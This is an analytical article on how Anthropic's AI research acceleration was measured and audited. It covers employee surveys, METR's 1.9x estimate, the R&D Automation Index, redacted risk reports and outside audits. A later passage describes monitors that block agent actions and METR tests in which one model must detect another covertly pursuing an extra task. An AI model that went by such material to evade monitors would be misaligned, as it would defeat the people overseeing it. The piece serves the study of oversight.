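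### What the count left out

The employees' written comments were more informative than their votes. They described a model with enough "raw power" for a junior researcher's work that lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large bodies of code. It couldn't manage an ordinary week-long task by itself. Readers can check whether the next model has the same weaknesses, which makes the comments more useful than the vote, much as the pathologists' ratings of individual features were more useful than their overall verdicts. The count of zero out of 16 is easier to quote, but it doesn't show what would have to change for the employees to answer yes.

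Anthropic replaced test scores with human judgment, but it reported that judgment mainly as a count. The survey is therefore not a clear example of an organization preferring soft information to hard information.

It also complicates the lesson of the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI let good scores outweigh its reviewers' unease, while Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions even though scores had reached or passed some of its limits. A general preference for numbers can't explain both decisions. In each case, the evidence that prevailed favored release, but two decisions can't establish a habit of favoring such evidence, and Anthropic's conclusion, unlike OpenAI's, seems to have been correct.

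Critics of Anthropic were harsher than METR. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Thezvi didn't go that far. He accepted that Opus 4.6 was probably below the threshold, partly because he still found the test results meaningful, but objected that Anthropic's policy required it to rule the ability out, not merely find it unlikely.

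### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

METR had another reason to distrust the survey. In a randomized trial in 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought the tools had cut it by about 20 percent, but the tools had increased it by 19 percent.

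The trial is evidence that people can do a job, believe that a tool sped them up, and be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Developers never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they don't get the clear feedback that reliable intuition requires. AI tools have improved a great deal since the trial, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 slowed anyone down. METR was especially skeptical that employees could judge the limits of a model they had only recently begun to use.

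Anthropic's employees have since reported increasingly large gains. In the Opus 4.6 survey, they estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. In March 2026, 130 research staff polled about a newer model, Mythos Preview, reported a median of about four times their usual output, according to gentic.news. By October, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

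METR treated the October figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its two reasons: people answered these informal Slack polls with little effort, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half waiting for experiments and discussing results. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and changes nothing else, a researcher thinking mainly of the coding could honestly answer "12", but the week's work would still take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 weeks, which makes the researcher only about 1.8 times as productive overall.

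Self-reports may still show a trend if people exaggerate by about the same factor each time. A doubling in their answers would then mean that AI had become about twice as helpful. But nobody has shown that the exaggeration stays constant, and the polls covered different people and asked about different models.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

For a later model, Anthropic could avoid some of the difficulty by comparing it with one it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the new model didn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Relative ability is easier to establish than absolute ability, but the comparison is only as reassuring as the earlier assessment, and it doesn't help with a model that does advance the frontier.

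By August, Anthropic was also considering whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. This addressed one of METR's criticisms, since the pace of progress could double long before AI replaced anyone completely. It also gave the company something to measure over time. Anthropic combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and can check whether its models' scores are rising faster than before.

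METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check of that question. From August to October, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5, but without data from the newest internal models.

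The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR also warned that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The McNamara fallacy is a likely problem with such an index, because research also requires the taste that employees found lacking in Opus 4.6.

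The index can't separate AI's contribution from other causes either. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of two could then depend on a guess about AI's share.

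#### A caveat that didn't reach the public

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much information can be lost when a company reports only whether it has crossed a fixed threshold. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

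The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader of that sentence alone would have thought the threshold was safely in the future, while people inside the company thought they might already have passed it. As with the briefing on the shuttle's O-rings, the version for a more distant audience left out the doubt. Here, though, the company may have wanted to keep the details confidential, and the shorter version was also more comfortable to publish.

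In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed (comment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

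### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research that AI carries out. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involvement.

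Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. It found that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

These figures come from records of actual work, an advantage over both a saturated test and an employee's forecast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much companies really automate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires evidence from inside companies. But a share of work doesn't measure speed or danger. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and now takes none. The rest would still take 74 percent of the original time, so research would go only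 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If METR is right that the pace has roughly doubled, most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as the larger share of work that Claude and people do together.

The share of tasks led by AI can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. A team might complete 100 tasks a month, 10 of them led by AI. If AI makes small experiments easier to run, the team might add 22 AI-led experiments that it would never have bothered with otherwise. AI would then lead 32 of 122 tasks, or 26 percent, although people would still lead the same 90 tasks. Tracking how researchers spend their time, one of the measures proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, would help distinguish these extra tasks from work that AI has taken over.

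Another problem is that the model is rating its own family's work. If Claude overstated its role by the same amount in February and August, the increase would still be real, but if a newer version did the rating and gave Claude more credit, part of the increase would be an artifact. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index with outside validation. People could also rate a random sample of the same records to measure how often they agree with Claude.

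The index puts a number on part of the concern. People fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, and a rising share of AI-led work is a warning sign of this but doesn't measure it. Anthropic also published some figures on control. In August, an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

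A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor rarely notices. Testers can find out which by giving agents tasks that the monitor should catch. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its experiments of this kind, in which one model had to detect whether another was pursuing an extra task alongside its assigned one. The monitoring model's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the other model. The share of such planted cases that a monitor catches would be more informative than the share of ordinary actions it blocks, and just as easy to publish.

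### What outsiders get to check

METR's November assessment shows the limits of publishing numbers when the reasons are secret. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but the 1.9 remained in the public version. METR said that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was assessing. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits from it. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

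In Porter's account, distrustful outsiders push experts toward figures that a stranger can check. Here the outsiders received a figure they couldn't fully check, along with the opinion of METR, a nonprofit that could. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its independence has grown. For the review of the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic could veto publication, but it didn't ask for any redactions. By November METR had the right to disclose that text had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that text.

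Outside audits are part of both Illinois's SB 315 and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. How much they would reveal depends on whether auditors examine numbers, reasons or both, as METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey shows. An auditor who only compared the reported count with the employees' answers would have found the missing response, while one who only asked whether Anthropic had followed its usual procedure might have found nothing wrong. Discovering that "unlikely" could mean a 49 percent chance required reading the question and asking whether the answers supported the conclusion.

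For each major claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed with the claim given everything it knew. A single pass or fail grade would have hidden the most useful finding, that Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6 but hadn't shown it.

So far, most of what outsiders learn about automated AI research depends on what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found these disclosures too patchy to measure how far the automation had gone. Anthropic plans to change this by embedding evaluators from several organizations. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, these evaluators will have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and will monitor figures such as the automation index. With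 that access, they could recheck Claude's ratings against the original records and interview employees who are uneasy about a model before anyone turns their answers into a count.
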